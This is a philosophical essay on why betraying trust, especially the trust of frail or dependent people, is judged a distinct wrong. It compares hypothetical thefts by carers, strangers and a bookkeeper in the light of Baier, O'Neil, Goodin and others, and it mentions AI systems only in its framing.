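# Betrayal of Trust as a Moral Wrong: Why It Is Judged Worse When the Victim Is Vulnerable, and What Follows for AI Systems

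## What trust, reliance, vulnerability and betrayal mean

A person who betrays trust wrongs someone by failing to do what they were trusted to do, when they knew of the trust and had an obligation to fulfil it. O'Neil (2017), in *Betraying Trust*, observes that the everyday way to express this wrong is "But I trusted you." People commonly think it worse than the same injury by a stranger, and worse still when the victim was old, ill or otherwise dependent on the person who did it. Moral philosophers came to the subject late. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier looked for a general account of the morality of trust relationships and found none, though lawyers, psychologists and sociologists had all worked on trust. The subject is now also relevant to AI systems, because people who are ill, isolated or very young confide in them and act on their answers.

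Four hypothetical thefts simplify the question. In each, the thief takes $20,000, the victim recovers none of it, and the loss is the same share of the victim's savings.

- Case A: an online thief robs a frail woman who has never dealt with him.
- Case B: a carer robs the frail woman who trusts her to pay the bills.
- Case C: a carer robs a frail client who distrusts her but has no other help.
- Case D: a bookkeeper robs a healthy employer who trusts him.

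Many people will probably judge case B the worst. It is harder to say why, because the victim trusts the carer, the victim is frail, and the carer has a position inside the victim's home. Any of these might explain the judgment.

### Reliance and trust

To rely on a person or thing is to act on the assumption that it will behave in a certain way. People rely on alarm clocks, and on each other in much the same way. Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but Baier says he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them.

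Trust, on Baier's account, is reliance on another person's goodwill, but people can rely on each other for other reasons. Suppose that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the only local shop. The customers still have to buy food there, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits to keep him careful. They are then relying on fear and self-interest, and they trust the shopkeeper only so far as they also count on him not to want them harmed. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) describes a wife who is sure that her husband will be faithful, but only because she controls the money and he knows about her spies. She may well be right about him, but she does not trust him.

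Trust depends on another person's goodwill and so exposes the truster to the limits of that goodwill, which is why Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She adds that the trusted person nearly always has some discretion, since looking after a thing properly means making decisions about it, and that this discretion makes ill will easier to hide. The carer in case B, for example, can explain a missing $900 as a plumber's bill. Trust therefore carries a special risk of harm that the truster has not yet noticed and that the other person can disguise as an honest decision.

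Few philosophers accept the goodwill account as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey entry by Carolyn McLeod, describes the main objections. People trust strangers to behave decently without assuming that the strangers feel goodwill towards them, so goodwill seems unnecessary for trust. It also seems insufficient, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's kindness to get her money, but nobody would say that he trusts her. Several rival theories therefore replace Baier's goodwill with an obligation or a commitment, so that the truster expects the other person to do what they ought to do. The entry reports little agreement on which theory is right. The dispute matters less for the four thefts, because the woman in case B and the employer in case D expect honesty on either view. Trust can mean here reliance on someone that includes an expectation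 of goodwill or of respect for an obligation.

In case C, the client relies on a carer she distrusts. People can still rely on others they no longer trust, as Baier's shoppers do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that those who must rely on someone they distrust try to keep as safe a distance as they can. The client might hide her bank card and count the cash. If the carer robs her anyway, the theft wrongs her and she has good reason to resent it. But O'Neil argues that only someone who trusts can suffer a betrayal of trust. If the carer had a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act loyally for a person over whose affairs one holds discretionary power), the carer has betrayed that duty. O'Neil thinks it misleading to call this a betrayal of trust, though many people do.

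### Betrayed, or only let down

Baier wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." She distinguishes three outcomes, which makes her sentence more careful than most paraphrases of it. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most of the literature for ignoring the difference between betraying someone and merely letting them down.

A John Updike story that Baier retells shows why it is worth distinguishing betrayal from letting someone down. A father coaxes his three-year-old son to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool, promising to catch him. The boy jumps, the father misses, and the boy goes under before his father pulls him out. The father let down a child who trusted him, but whether he betrayed him depends on what he owed him. If he owed the boy a safe landing, there is a case for calling the failure a betrayal. If he owed him affection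 and an honest attempt, he only misjudged the jump. Baier treats it as a well-meant failure and remarks that incompetence is easier to remedy than ill will. In the story, the boy goes on trusting his father.

So a person betrays trust only if they know they are trusted and fail to do something they were both trusted and obliged to do. O'Neil says that nobody can betray trust they are unaware of. If the carer in case B makes an honest mistake with an account number and the electricity company cuts off the supply, she has let the woman down but has not betrayed her. When she moves $20,000 into her own account, she meets every part of the definition, as does the bookkeeper in case D.

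### Trust as a readiness to feel betrayed

The philosopher Richard Holton (1994) distinguished trust from reliance differently, by the stance of the person who trusts. On his account, she treats the other as a person responsible for his actions rather than as an object whose behaviour she predicts. She has "a readiness to feel betrayal" if he fails her, and to feel gratitude if he does not. In Holton's example, a climber can grab either a rope or her partner's hand. She may think them equally reliable, but she trusts someone only if she takes the hand.

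The account is attractive because it does not require the truster to believe anything about goodwill. It also handles Holton's own example of the confidence trickster, who would be annoyed if his victim refused to hand over her money but would hardly feel betrayed.

According to the Stanford entry, critics including Karen Jones and Philip Nickel object that a readiness to feel betrayed does not explain when the feeling is justified. People sometimes fail by accident to do what others trust them to do, and feeling betrayed is then a mistake. If the carer in case B pays every bill on time but a fault at the bank sends the money astray, the woman may wrongly feel betrayed until someone explains. Conversely, if the carer steals the money and the woman dies before anyone opens a bank statement, she never feels betrayed, but it would be strange to conclude that the carer did not betray her.

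O'Neil raises a related objection to accounts that describe the truster's psychology. He argues that such a description can explain why she is disposed to feel betrayed, but that we need a moral explanation of what the trusted person owed her to understand how her trust makes it possible for someone actually to betray her. This seems right, and it limits Holton's account. That account may describe well what trusting someone is like, but it cannot settle whether the carer in case B commits a wrong that the carer in case C does not, because we cannot measure what the carer owed the victim by how strongly she feels betrayed or how readily she would feel that way.

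### Two sources of vulnerability

The word "vulnerable" covers two conditions that often occur together. The first is the exposure a person takes on by trusting, as when she leaves her money or secrets with someone else. The second is prior dependence, which is exposure due to age, illness, crisis, poverty or isolation, and which she has even if she trusts no one. Baier's example is the infant, who is among those "maximally vulnerable, whether or not they give trust". She adds that to judge whether a trust relationship is morally decent, one must consider both a person's position within it and the position she would be in without the trust.

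That comparison lets us roughly tell the two conditions apart by asking how much of the exposure would remain if the victim stopped trusting. The employer in case D could hire an auditor tomorrow or do the books himself, which would remove most of his exposure to the bookkeeper. The client in case C already distrusts the carer but is nearly as exposed as before, because the carer can still go anywhere in the house. The woman in case B is in between. If she grew suspicious, she could ask a relative to check the statements, but she would still need someone to look after her, and Baier points out that a caretaker is among the people best placed to harm what is in her care.

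| Case | Vulnerability created by trust in the thief | Prior dependence |
|---|---|---|
| A: online thief, frail woman | None | Yes, but not on the thief |
| B: carer, trusting woman | Yes: she leaves the bills to the carer | Yes, partly on the thief |
| C: carer, distrustful client | None | Yes, heavily on the thief |
| D: bookkeeper, healthy employer | Yes: he leaves the accounts to the bookkeeper | None |

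Cases B and C are the most useful to compare. Both victims are frail and both thieves are carers, so if the theft in case B is worse, the most likely reason is the victim's trust. If the two seem equally bad, trust may matter less than people suppose, and the carer's power over someone who cannot manage without her may matter more. Cases B and D involve the same trust but different degrees of dependence, though the comparison is less clean because the thief's job changes along with the victim's health. In cases A and C, neither victim trusts the thief, but only the carer in case C has taken on the job of looking after her victim.

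The victim in each of the four cases has at least one kind of exposure. A fifth case, in which a stranger robs a healthy adult, would have a victim with neither. Comparing that case with case A would show how much frailty matters by itself.

### Three claims about why betrayal is worse

Someone who says that betrayal is worse than an equal theft by a stranger may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different support.

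The most modest explanation is that betrayal does more damage. In O'Neil's example, a woman trusts someone not to steal her laptop and so does not back up her work. When he steals it, she loses the work too, and the theft is a more serious wrong because her trust made its consequences worse. The woman in case B may have stopped opening her bank statements because the carer was handling them, so that unpaid bills pile up on top of the missing $20,000. She may also lose confidence in her own judgement, and she certainly loses her carer. Some of this damage has little to do with trust, however. The client in case C loses the only help she had, although she never trusted the woman who gave it. Showing that victims like these suffer more than the victims of strangers would therefore not by itself show that betrayal was the cause.

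A stronger claim is that betrayal is an additional wrong, beyond the theft and its consequences. O'Neil defends this by pointing out that "I trusted you" makes sense as a complaint even from someone who lost nothing by trusting. He compares betrayal to stealing from a friend, which violates her property rights, as any theft would, and is also disloyal. For him, the extra wrong in betrayal is the breach of a second-order obligation, an obligation to respect another obligation that already exists. A variation on case B separates this claim from the one about damage. Suppose the carer takes the $20,000 but puts it back before any bill falls due, and the woman dies without finding out. The betrayal has done her no extra damage, but if it is an additional wrong, the carer has still wronged her in a way that a hacker who borrowed and returned the same money would not have.

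The broadest claim is that all wrongdoing is a breach of trust. People do trust one another widely. Baier observes that travellers fall asleep on trains among strangers, and that readers in lonely library stacks trust the other people there "to be searching for books, not victims." One might infer that everybody trusts everybody to respect certain basic obligations, and that violating any of them breaches that trust. But then the online thief in case A has breached trust too, so the difference between him and the carer in case B would have to lie in the kind or amount of trust broken. The claim also fits badly with case C, whose victim has told anyone who will listen that the carer is a thief.

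All three are claims about what betrayal does or what makes it wrong. The claim that people judge betrayal worse is about the people judging, and it could be true even if the other three were false. People might be reacting to the victim's frailty and calling it betrayal. They might assume that a carer who robs her own client has a worse character than a hacker, or is more likely to do it again. They might suppose that the trusting victim lost more, even after hearing that the sums were identical. Conversely, betrayal might be an additional wrong that most people fail to notice.

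A survey of victims can provide evidence on whether betrayal does more damage, and an experiment can measure how harshly people judge it. Neither can establish by itself that betrayal involves a further wrong beyond the damage. O'Neil appeals to ordinary thought here, remarking that there is a reason we have the concept of a betrayal of trust at all. That is some evidence of a further wrong, since a complaint that people find so natural deserves an explanation. But the damage that betrayal so often does might be explanation enough, and ruling that out would require an account of exactly what the carer in case B owed her client because of the trust.

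## Philosophical argument: betrayal as a wrong added to the harm

O'Neil tries to identify the obligation that the carer in case B had because her client trusted her, and that the online thief in case A did not have. He draws five conditions for this obligation from what people mean when they accuse someone of betraying their trust. Then he looks for something that could create an obligation that meets them.

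### Five conditions

Suppose that a woman trusts a friend to pick her up after work, and he betrays her trust by staying at home. The obligation he violates is, on O'Neil's analysis:

- special, because he owes it to her in particular and nobody but him can violate it;
- specific, because it requires him to pick her up, so that he can betray her trust even if he arranges another ride or warns her in good time;
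- exclusive, because it requires nothing else, so that if she never trusted him not to steal from her, stealing from her would not betray her trust;
- based on trust, because "you never trusted me" would always be a defence;
- based on knowledge of the trust, because he cannot betray trust that he does not know about.

Specificity is the condition that matters most for comparing betrayal with harm. If the friend could meet his obligation just by making sure she got home, betraying her would be little more than leaving her worse off. Specificity is also the easiest condition to doubt, since many people would forgive a friend who sent a taxi. But they could forgive him and still think he had not done what she trusted him to do.

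### Sara, Andy and the mice

O'Neil uses one example to test possible sources of the obligation. Andy has registered for a conference and is relying on Sara to feed his laboratory mice while he is away. If nobody feeds them, they will die, which would set his dissertation back by at least two years. Sara knows that he is relying on her, but she is not the lab's animal technician and has done nothing to encourage him to.

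Andy's reliance might oblige Sara to do something, because it would be callous to let the mice die when she could easily prevent it. But this obligation isn't special to Sara, because a colleague, Jonathan, who knew about the problem and could help as easily would have it too, while only Sara could betray Andy's trust. The obligation also isn't specific, because Sara could meet it without feeding the mice herself, by asking someone else to do it or by warning Andy before he leaves.

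Suppose Andy expects Sara to help out of affection. He hopes they will become friends, and it would mean something to him if she fed the mice for his sake. Jonathan cannot give him that, and a polite warning from Sara might not either, so an obligation to respond to his hope could well be both special and specific. But Sara has no such obligation, because they are not friends yet and wanting her affection does not entitle him to it.

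Sara takes on more responsibility if she invites Andy's trust. She might tell him that she plans to feed the mice and that he should go ahead and register, but that she reserves the right to change her mind. If he trusts her on that basis, she has a responsibility that Jonathan does not, and should go to more trouble than Jonathan would. She can still change her mind, provided she warns Andy in time. Only a promise would bind her to feed the mice, and it would bind her just as much if Andy accepted it while thinking her hopeless and she knew he thought so, because a promise does not need his trust.

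O'Neil directs this argument at Daniel Friedrich and Nicholas Southwood, whose essay "Promises and Trust" (2011) explains promises through trust. As he quotes them, a person who makes a promise invites trust and, if the other person accepts, incurs "an obligation not to betray the trust she has invited". Breaking the promise is wrong because it violates that obligation. O'Neil points out that they require only acceptance, not actual trust. Friedrich and Southwood could answer that nobody ought to escape a promise by making it to a sceptic. That is a good defence of their theory of promising, but it means that Sara's obligation does not depend on whether Andy trusts her. It therefore doesn't explain what complaint Andy could make by saying "I trusted you" that a sceptic could not.

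O'Neil concludes that trust can only add a second-order obligation to one that already exists. Sara's promise already obliges her to feed the mice. If Andy also trusts her to keep the promise, and she knows it, she has a further obligation with exactly the same content, and she would violate both by backing out with a warning the night before. The existing obligation can also be the ordinary duty not to steal, which the carer in case B and the bookkeeper in case D violate. It follows that nobody can betray trust without also committing some other wrong.

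### Trust as a gift and trust as an honour

Sara has to feed the mice anyway, so it is not obvious why Andy's trust should make any difference to her. One possible reason O'Neil considers is that trust is a gift that calls for gratitude. Parents sometimes leave an irresponsible teenager in charge of the house for a weekend, hoping the responsibility will improve him. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. Nobody can simply decide to believe that someone is reliable, but the parents can decide to trust him in this way because they do not expect him to behave well. They also take a risk for his benefit, so if he wrecks the house, he is ungrateful as well as careless.

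Explaining betrayal as ingratitude of this kind counts too many wrongs as betrayals. Suppose that Andy thinks Sara unreliable but trusts her to keep her promise as a favour, to help her become more reliable. Wronging a benefactor in any way is ungrateful. If Sara feeds the mice faithfully but borrows Andy's car without asking, she is ungrateful, and on this theory she has betrayed his trust, though he never trusted her about the car. The obligation is therefore not exclusive. Therapeutic trust is also unusual, and a theory on which only such trust can be betrayed would leave out the woman in case B, who fully expects her carer to be honest.

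That expectation is the basis of O'Neil's own answer. The woman thinks the carer is obliged not to steal from her, and she expects the carer to respect that obligation because she thinks the carer is reliably disposed to do so. Thinking this of someone honours them. The disposition need not be perfect, but it has to be the carer's own and not a matter of luck. O'Neil borrows an example from the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, in which a parent thinks the babysitter would neglect the child if the babysitter's friends came to visit. The parent does not really trust the babysitter, however unlikely the visit. Similarly, a client who leaves cash in a drawer only because she assumes the carer will never look there does not honour the carer's honesty.

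A person who is honoured need not give anything in return, but she should live up to the honour in the respect that it concerns. If an employer admires an employee's talent but has no illusions about her work ethic, she can slack off without failing to appreciate his good opinion. Likewise, Sara can take Andy's car and still live up to his opinion of her as someone who will keep this promise. The obligation is exclusive, as well as special and specific, and it exists only if Andy thinks well of her and she knows that he does.

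O'Neil's account is easier to accept if one considers the insult in letting down a frail woman, even if "honour" may seem too polite a word for what she gives the carer who holds her bank card. The carer might forge receipts for months because she badly wants her client to go on thinking her honest. She values the client's good opinion in the sense that she wants to keep it, but she does nothing to deserve it, and a client who found the forged receipts would hardly take comfort in them. The client could complain of her losses, and also that the carer had treated her good opinion with contempt.

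### Trust that nobody invited

On this account, trust can create an obligation even if the trusted person never asked to be trusted. In O'Neil's example, a traveller trusts a stranger at an airport not to run off with her luggage while she goes to the bathroom. If the stranger knows she trusts him and takes the luggage anyway, he can betray her trust as well as rob her.

Jackson (2000), in *The Sense and Sensibility of Betrayal*, holds that nobody can violate trust they have not accepted. In his example, from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, Willoughby courts Marianne and then becomes engaged to a wealthy woman. Jackson thinks it would be harder to say that Willoughby had violated Marianne's trust if he had told her all along that he meant to marry for money. Acceptance can be tacit, as when people become doctors, lawyers or priests and so announce that others can trust them with certain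 things. *Demoralising Trust*, a paper against theories that build moral expectations into trust, gives a reason for a condition like this. If people could impose obligations on others just by entrusting things to them, trust would be a kind of coercive power.

O'Neil answers this worry well. The traveller cannot choose to believe that the stranger is honest, so she is not exercising a power over him. Her belief also gives him no new task, since he was never free to take the luggage. Her trust does expose him to an additional charge if he steals it, but he can avoid that charge by not stealing. Willoughby's case is different. If he had been candid, he would have owed Marianne no engagement, and her trust would have had no existing obligation to reinforce.

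A more practical difficulty with the airport example is that the stranger may not know that the traveller trusts him. O'Neil accepts that people often cannot tell in a single encounter whether someone trusts them, and the traveller might have left her bags without thinking about thieves. Cases B and D avoid both difficulties, because the carer and the bookkeeper accepted jobs that partly involve looking after someone else's money, and both know that their victims trust them.

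### Keeping faith without doing as promised

Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, argues that a person can fail to do what they promised without betraying anyone. He imagines a farmer who has promised to harvest the crops of two friends, Albert and Andrew, while they are away. A swarm of locusts arrives, and the farmer spends his time fighting it off. This protects the crops of Albert, whose farm is next door, but not those of Andrew, who lives further away. The farmer could have harvested Albert's crops instead, but that would have damaged them more. Hinchman concludes that the farmer owes Andrew an apology and Albert only an explanation. The farmer disappointed Albert's trust by not doing what he promised, but he did not betray it, because he remained faithful to the purpose they both understood the promise to have.

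The same reasoning applies to an honest carer who has promised to pay every bill and then refuses to pay a fraudulent invoice for roof repairs. She has not done what she promised, but she has been loyal to her client. If she recognised the fraud and paid the invoice anyway because she had promised to pay every bill, she would have betrayed her client even though she did what she promised.

This looks like an objection to O'Neil's condition that the obligation be specific, but he can answer most of it. His second-order obligation copies an existing one, so if the promise no longer required a harvest once the locusts came, the farmer had no obligation left to disrespect. He and Hinchman probably still disagree about some cases. If Sara promises to feed the mice and then sends Jonathan because she would rather stay at home, O'Neil's account implies that she betrays Andy's trust. Hinchman would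 presumably ask what she and Andy understood the promise to be for, and if it was for keeping the mice alive, sending Jonathan is enough. Hinchman's view seems closer to what most people mean when they promise to look after somebody's mice.

Hinchman is less persuasive about honest misunderstandings. He imagines a woman from the American South who promises to grill at a picnic in the North. The temperature drops almost to freezing, and she assumes nobody could expect her to grill in such weather, though everyone does. Hinchman thinks she betrays their trust, though he accepts that she bears them no ill will and that resentment would be out of place. The obvious objection is that she has only let them down. He replies that betrayal need not be a moral failure, because the point of trusting someone is to gain reasons for making plans, and she has failed to supply those reasons. But if a betrayal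 can be too innocent to resent, betrayal alone cannot explain why robbing a trusting client is morally worse than robbing a stranger.

### Loyalty and close relationships

In *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, the philosopher Rowland Stout argues that a breach of trust is a betrayal only if it is also disloyal, and he takes loyalty to mean taking someone's side against possible rivals. An academic who misses a journal editor's deadline lets the editor down, but one who finishes the promised paper and sends it to a rival journal may betray him. A getaway driver who fails to steal a fast car lets the gang down, but she betrays them if she tells the police about the robbery. A passer-by who promises the gang to keep quiet and then tells the police breaks their trust, but Stout says he does not betray them, because he was never one of them.

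The passer-by and O'Neil's stranger at the airport are doubtful cases for the same reason. The robbers might well say that the passer-by had betrayed them. Stout can reply that resentment is enough to express their complaint, and he concedes that there is no hard and fast rule about when to use the word "betrayal". Theft is a harder case for his account. A carer who passed her client's bank details to a gang would side with the gang against the client, and so would betray her on Stout's definition. But a carer who keeps the $20,000 serves no rival except herself. If her own interest counts as the rival, almost any selfish breach of trust becomes disloyal, including that of an academic who misses his deadline to go on holiday.

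The philosopher Avishai Margalit, in *On Betrayal* (2017), restricts betrayal to injuries to "thick" relations, such as those between family members or friends. He contrasts these with the "thin" relations between people who have little in common beyond being human. Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, comes to a similar view by asking what it is to feel betrayed. People who feel betrayed and people who feel disappointed may both be angry, sad or disgusted, but Cogley argues that only those who feel betrayed are reacting to the rupture of an important relationship. Such relationships entitle people to each other's goodwill, which a confidence trickster cannot claim from his victim.

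The best objection to such views is that people also trust strangers and tradesmen. Cogley considers a customer whose dry cleaner returns her new shirt with a tear in it. He replies that she will normally feel angry and disappointed rather than betrayed, and that if she does feel betrayed, it is because she has come to see the cleaner as more than a tradesman, perhaps after years of talking about their lives. That is plausible for a torn shirt, which is usually an accident. But if the cleaner found $500 in a pocket and kept it, even a new customer might reasonably tell him that she had trusted him. Closeness more plausibly affects how much a betrayal hurts than whether one has taken place.

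### Attachment and the feeling of betrayal

Kirton's *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security* explains why betrayal hurts. He argues that adults need to matter to other people for their own sake, much as small children need their caregivers. When someone they trust lets them down, they may learn that they do not matter to that person, and they feel abandoned. One of his examples is a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. After about twelve hours a destroyer reached the survivors and took the officers out of the lifeboats first. The enlisted men clinging to a raft had to wait another six or seven hours, and some of them drowned. Kirton thinks the veteran understood the rule that officers went first, so nobody had broken a commitment to him. The veteran was most traumatised by realising that his own side thought him expendable.

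People also trust plumbers, to whom they have no attachment. Kirton replies that people are attached to the wider group, and that a stranger who lets them down can make them feel they do not count in it. He cites the effects of isolation on solo sailors and prisoners in solitary confinement. This is reasonable as psychology, but almost any slight could threaten such a general attachment.

Kirton separates the feeling of betrayal from the act and tries to explain the feeling. He accepts that it can be real even when nobody deserves blame. *Demoralising Trust* describes two close friends who spend a year apart. When one of them comes home, she finds that the other's interests have changed and his affection has cooled. He treats her kindly and honestly, but the friendship ends. Her disappointment may be as painful as a betrayal, even though she has nothing to accuse him of.

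Attachment therefore helps explain how much damage betrayal does, but it cannot show that betrayal is an additional wrong. It also matters for case C, because Kirton denies that distrust protects people from feeling betrayed. In his example, Yolanda strongly suspects that her partner Xavier is cheating, but she is still badly hurt when she finds out she was right. Only detachment would have protected her. If the client in case C has grown fond of a carer she knows to be dishonest, the theft may hurt her as much as if she had trusted the carer.

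### The accounts applied to the four thefts

None of these philosophers discusses the four thefts, but their accounts imply roughly the verdicts below. The table leaves out case A because the victim had no dealings with the online thief, so the theft would not be a betrayal on any of the accounts.

| Account | B: carer, trusting woman | C: carer, distrustful client | D: bookkeeper, healthy employer |
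|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil | Betrayal of trust | No betrayal of trust | Betrayal of trust |
| Friedrich and Southwood | Breach of invited trust | The same, if the client accepted the carer's promise to be honest | Breach of invited trust |
| Hinchman | Betrayal | None, because the client relies on the carer without trusting her | Betrayal |
| Stout | Betrayal, if the job demands loyalty | The same, despite her distrust | Betrayal, if the job demands loyalty |
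| Margalit | Betrayal, if the two are close | Betrayal, if the two are close | Probably none |
| Kirton | She will probably feel betrayed | She may feel betrayed | He may feel betrayed |

Stout counts case C as a betrayal of trust, even though the client has no trust in her carer, because he thinks that trusting is a way of behaving as well as an attitude. A climber with nothing else to hold may grab the hand of a partner he distrusts, and in doing so he is trusting the partner to hold on. The client who lets her carer in every morning because nobody else will come is in much the same position. Stout uses this distinction to explain how Judas could betray Jesus, who expected it. O'Neil can agree that Judas was disloyal but deny that he betrayed any trust. O'Neil's position seems better on case C, because the carer could truthfully tell her client, "You never trusted me." That would be outrageous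 to say to someone she had just robbed, but it would be a correct reply to the accusation that she had betrayed her client's trust.

O'Neil gives the clearest explanation of what case B adds to case A. Both thieves violate the woman's property rights, but the carer also knows that the woman thinks her honest and fails to live up to that belief. He does not say how much this adds, but he does say that the honour is greater the more reliable the truster believes the other person to be, which suggests that the insult is greater too. If so, a carer could reduce the wrong she does by letting her client see in advance that she is a thief, even if the client cannot replace her. O'Neil can point out that she would still be guilty of theft, and perhaps of breaking a fiduciary duty. But it is strange that the warning should make her conduct less wrong when it leaves her client no better off.

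His account also gives no extra weight to the victim's frailty. The woman in case B and the employer in case D may think equally well of the people who rob them, and if so, they confer the same honour and suffer the same insult. On this account, it makes no difference to the betrayal that she cannot manage without help while he could do the books himself. The account fits more dependent victims even less well. To confer the honour, a person has to regard someone as having an obligation to her and expect them to respect it. A baby cannot do that, and neither can someone with advanced dementia who no longer knows that she has a carer or a bank account. A carer who empties that bank account betrays no trust in O'Neil's sense. Few people would think this theft less serious than the one in case B, so its seriousness must come from something other than the victim's trust.

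## Philosophical argument: power over a dependent person

The theft from a woman with advanced dementia needs an explanation that does not rely on her trust. One possible explanation is that her money is safe only as long as the carer chooses to leave it alone. She cannot check the account, complain or find another carer, and the carer knows this. Some philosophers think this kind of dependence gives the stronger person special duties. If so, the carers in cases B and C had duties that the online thief in case A did not, whether or not their clients trusted them.

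### Goodin's argument from dependence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* (2002) defines special obligations as those that people owe only to some others, such as friends and family, unlike natural duties, which they owe to everyone. A common explanation is that people take on special obligations voluntarily, by promising or agreeing to something. The political theorist Robert Goodin rejects this explanation in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds write in *Vulnerability* (2014) that, in his view, many of our most important duties, above all those to family, come from relationships we did not choose.

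Goodin thinks that in all these duties, one person's interests depend on what another person does. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on his book, states his conclusion as the principle that people have special responsibilities to protect others "to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable" to their choices or dependent on them. For Goodin, a person is always vulnerable to a particular person in a particular respect. An old man might be vulnerable to his carer for his meals and to his nephew for his savings. Anyone who can help him has some duty to do so, but the person he is most vulnerable to has the strongest duty.

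Goodin used this argument to defend the welfare state. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985), he points out that far more people are vulnerable to us than we have ever made commitments to. If vulnerability creates the duties we already accept, we must also accept duties to these other people, and he thinks a welfare state is a good way to fulfil some of them.

The argument applies easily to case C, because distrusting the carer does not make the client any less dependent on her. The carer's duty is at least as strong as in case B, and perhaps stronger, since her client has no other help. The woman with dementia can do nothing to protect herself, so her carer has the strongest duty. The bookkeeper in case D has a weaker duty, because his employer can manage without him. Unlike O'Neil's account, this ranking gives weight to the victim's frailty.

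### Where the argument proves too much

Suppose the woman in case B collapses in the street while her carer is at home, and the only person nearby is a passer-by with a phone. For the moment she depends on him more than on anyone else, so under Goodin's principle his duty to help is as strong as the carer's would be. That may be right, since he ought to call an ambulance. But suppose the carer is there too, and also has a phone. The woman now depends equally on both of them, yet most people would say that calling was the carer's job, and that if both walked away, the carer would have behaved worse.

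A defender of Goodin could reply that the carer made the woman more dependent on her by taking the job. The woman's relatives visit less because they assume that someone is looking after her, and the agency sends nobody else. This explains why carers generally owe their clients more than passers-by do, but not why the carer has the greater duty in the street, where the woman depends equally on the carer and a passer-by. Part of that duty seems to come simply from having agreed to look after her. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, a companion essay on Goodin, similarly holds that many special duties arise from vulnerability combined with voluntary undertakings and reciprocity, though it accepts that not all come from voluntary acts.

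Case A raises another difficulty. Once the online thief has the woman's password, her savings depend on his choices as much as a client's savings depend on a dishonest carer's. If power over her interests is enough to create a special responsibility, he acquired one by breaking into her account. It is more natural to say that he had only the duty everyone has not to steal from her. In that case, power alone does not create the special duty, and the carer's duty must come partly from her position.

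Vida Panitch and Chad Horne make a more general objection in *Vulnerability, Health Care, and Need*. They call vulnerability a "middle-man" because being vulnerable only means being at risk of some harm, and the harm is what matters morally. They are arguing against using vulnerability to justify the welfare state, and they accept that people have duties to those who depend on them and duties not to exploit them. Their objection still applies to the four thefts. A frail woman may be more likely than a healthy man to lose $20,000, but if both lose it, her greater risk beforehand does not make her loss larger.

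If dependence makes the theft worse, it must do so in some other way. It might make the carer's duty stricter, or the carer might have used it to commit the theft.

### People who never chose to trust

Baier also thinks agreement cannot explain what people owe to those in their power, and infants are her main example. She complains that moral philosophers have concentrated on contracts between adults of roughly equal power. An infant cannot make a contract, and adults cannot trust someone just because he says "Trust me!" Baier supposes that infants are born with some trust in whoever feeds them and keep it until something destroys it. Trust is much easier to maintain than to start, so it would be hard to explain how anyone came to trust if none of it were innate.

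A parent's duty to a child does not depend on repayment either. Baier points out that parents who knew their child would die within ten years, and so would never look after them in old age, would owe the child just as much care. She also notes that the wives, servants and slaves of earlier centuries mostly did not choose the people they had to trust or distrust. A morality based on voluntary agreement explains little of what others owed them.

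The client in case C knows exactly what her carer is like. Baier writes that people in her position, whose interests conflict with those of the powerful, usually have to leave what they value exposed, and so have "to act as if they trusted, although they feel proper distrust." The client hands over her keys every morning, and a stranger might think she trusted the carer. But if the carer later defended herself by saying that the client gave her the keys, she would be treating something the client had to do as something she consented to.

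### Baier's test

Baier proposes a test of whether a trust relationship is morally sound. The relationship is bad to the extent that either party keeps it going by relying on something about the other that would weaken if the other knew about the reliance. Her example is a husband who leaves the care of the children to his wife. If he counts on her love for them, telling her so will not weaken it. If he counts on her fear of losing his financial support, finding this out will give her a reason to look for ways to escape his control. The wife may fail the test too, if she is secretly breaking his trust and counting on his gullibility.

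The carer in case B clearly fails the test. She relies on her client not to read the bank statements, and a client who learned this would start reading them. The bookkeeper in case D fails for the same reason. Case C is less clear. Baier designed the test for trust relationships, so it may not apply to a client who trusts nobody. If it does apply, the carer may pass, because she relies on her client having no other help. The client has always known this and is angry about it, but she still has nobody else to care for her.

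Baier recognises a limitation of this kind. She assumes that people normally have enough spirit to resist once they know how others are using them, and concedes that if they do not, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass my test." She does not claim it is the only test. The test is better at exposing deceit than domination, so it works best for victims who could act on what they learned.

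She also warns that applying the test can destroy healthy trust. A daughter who questions an honest carer about every receipt may satisfy herself that the carer is honest but drive the carer to resign.

### When help makes people more vulnerable

In the cases so far, the victim is already weak when the relationship begins, but relationships can also make people weaker. *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) introduced a classification of vulnerability that allows for this.

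- Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people. Everyone has it, but infants and people who are old or ill have more of it.
- Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. A flood may leave a family in trouble for a few months if they have insurance and a competent government, and for many years if they have neither.
- Pathogenic vulnerability is a type of situational vulnerability that comes from abusive relationships, from injustice, or from attempts to help that make things worse. One of Mackenzie's examples is a teenager who is homeless after sexual abuse at home and then suffers further abuse in a shelter.

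Prior dependence, as in cases B and C, can be inherent or situational. Either kind can lead to pathogenic vulnerability, and trust can contribute. Mackenzie (2020), in *Vulnerability, Insecurity and the Pathologies of Trust and Distrust*, illustrates this with Fiona McFarlane's novel *The Night Guest*. Ruth, a widow in her mid-seventies, lives alone in an isolated house on the Australian coast. A stranger, Frida, arrives with a suitcase and says the government has sent her to help for an hour a day. Frida soon fills the pantry, so that Ruth no longer needs to go into town, takes over the banking and bills, and arranges the sale of the car. When Ruth discovers that Frida has moved in, Frida insists that Ruth invited her. Ruth is certain this is a lie, but she begins to doubt her own mind. Eventually Frida takes her to the bank to write a very large cheque.

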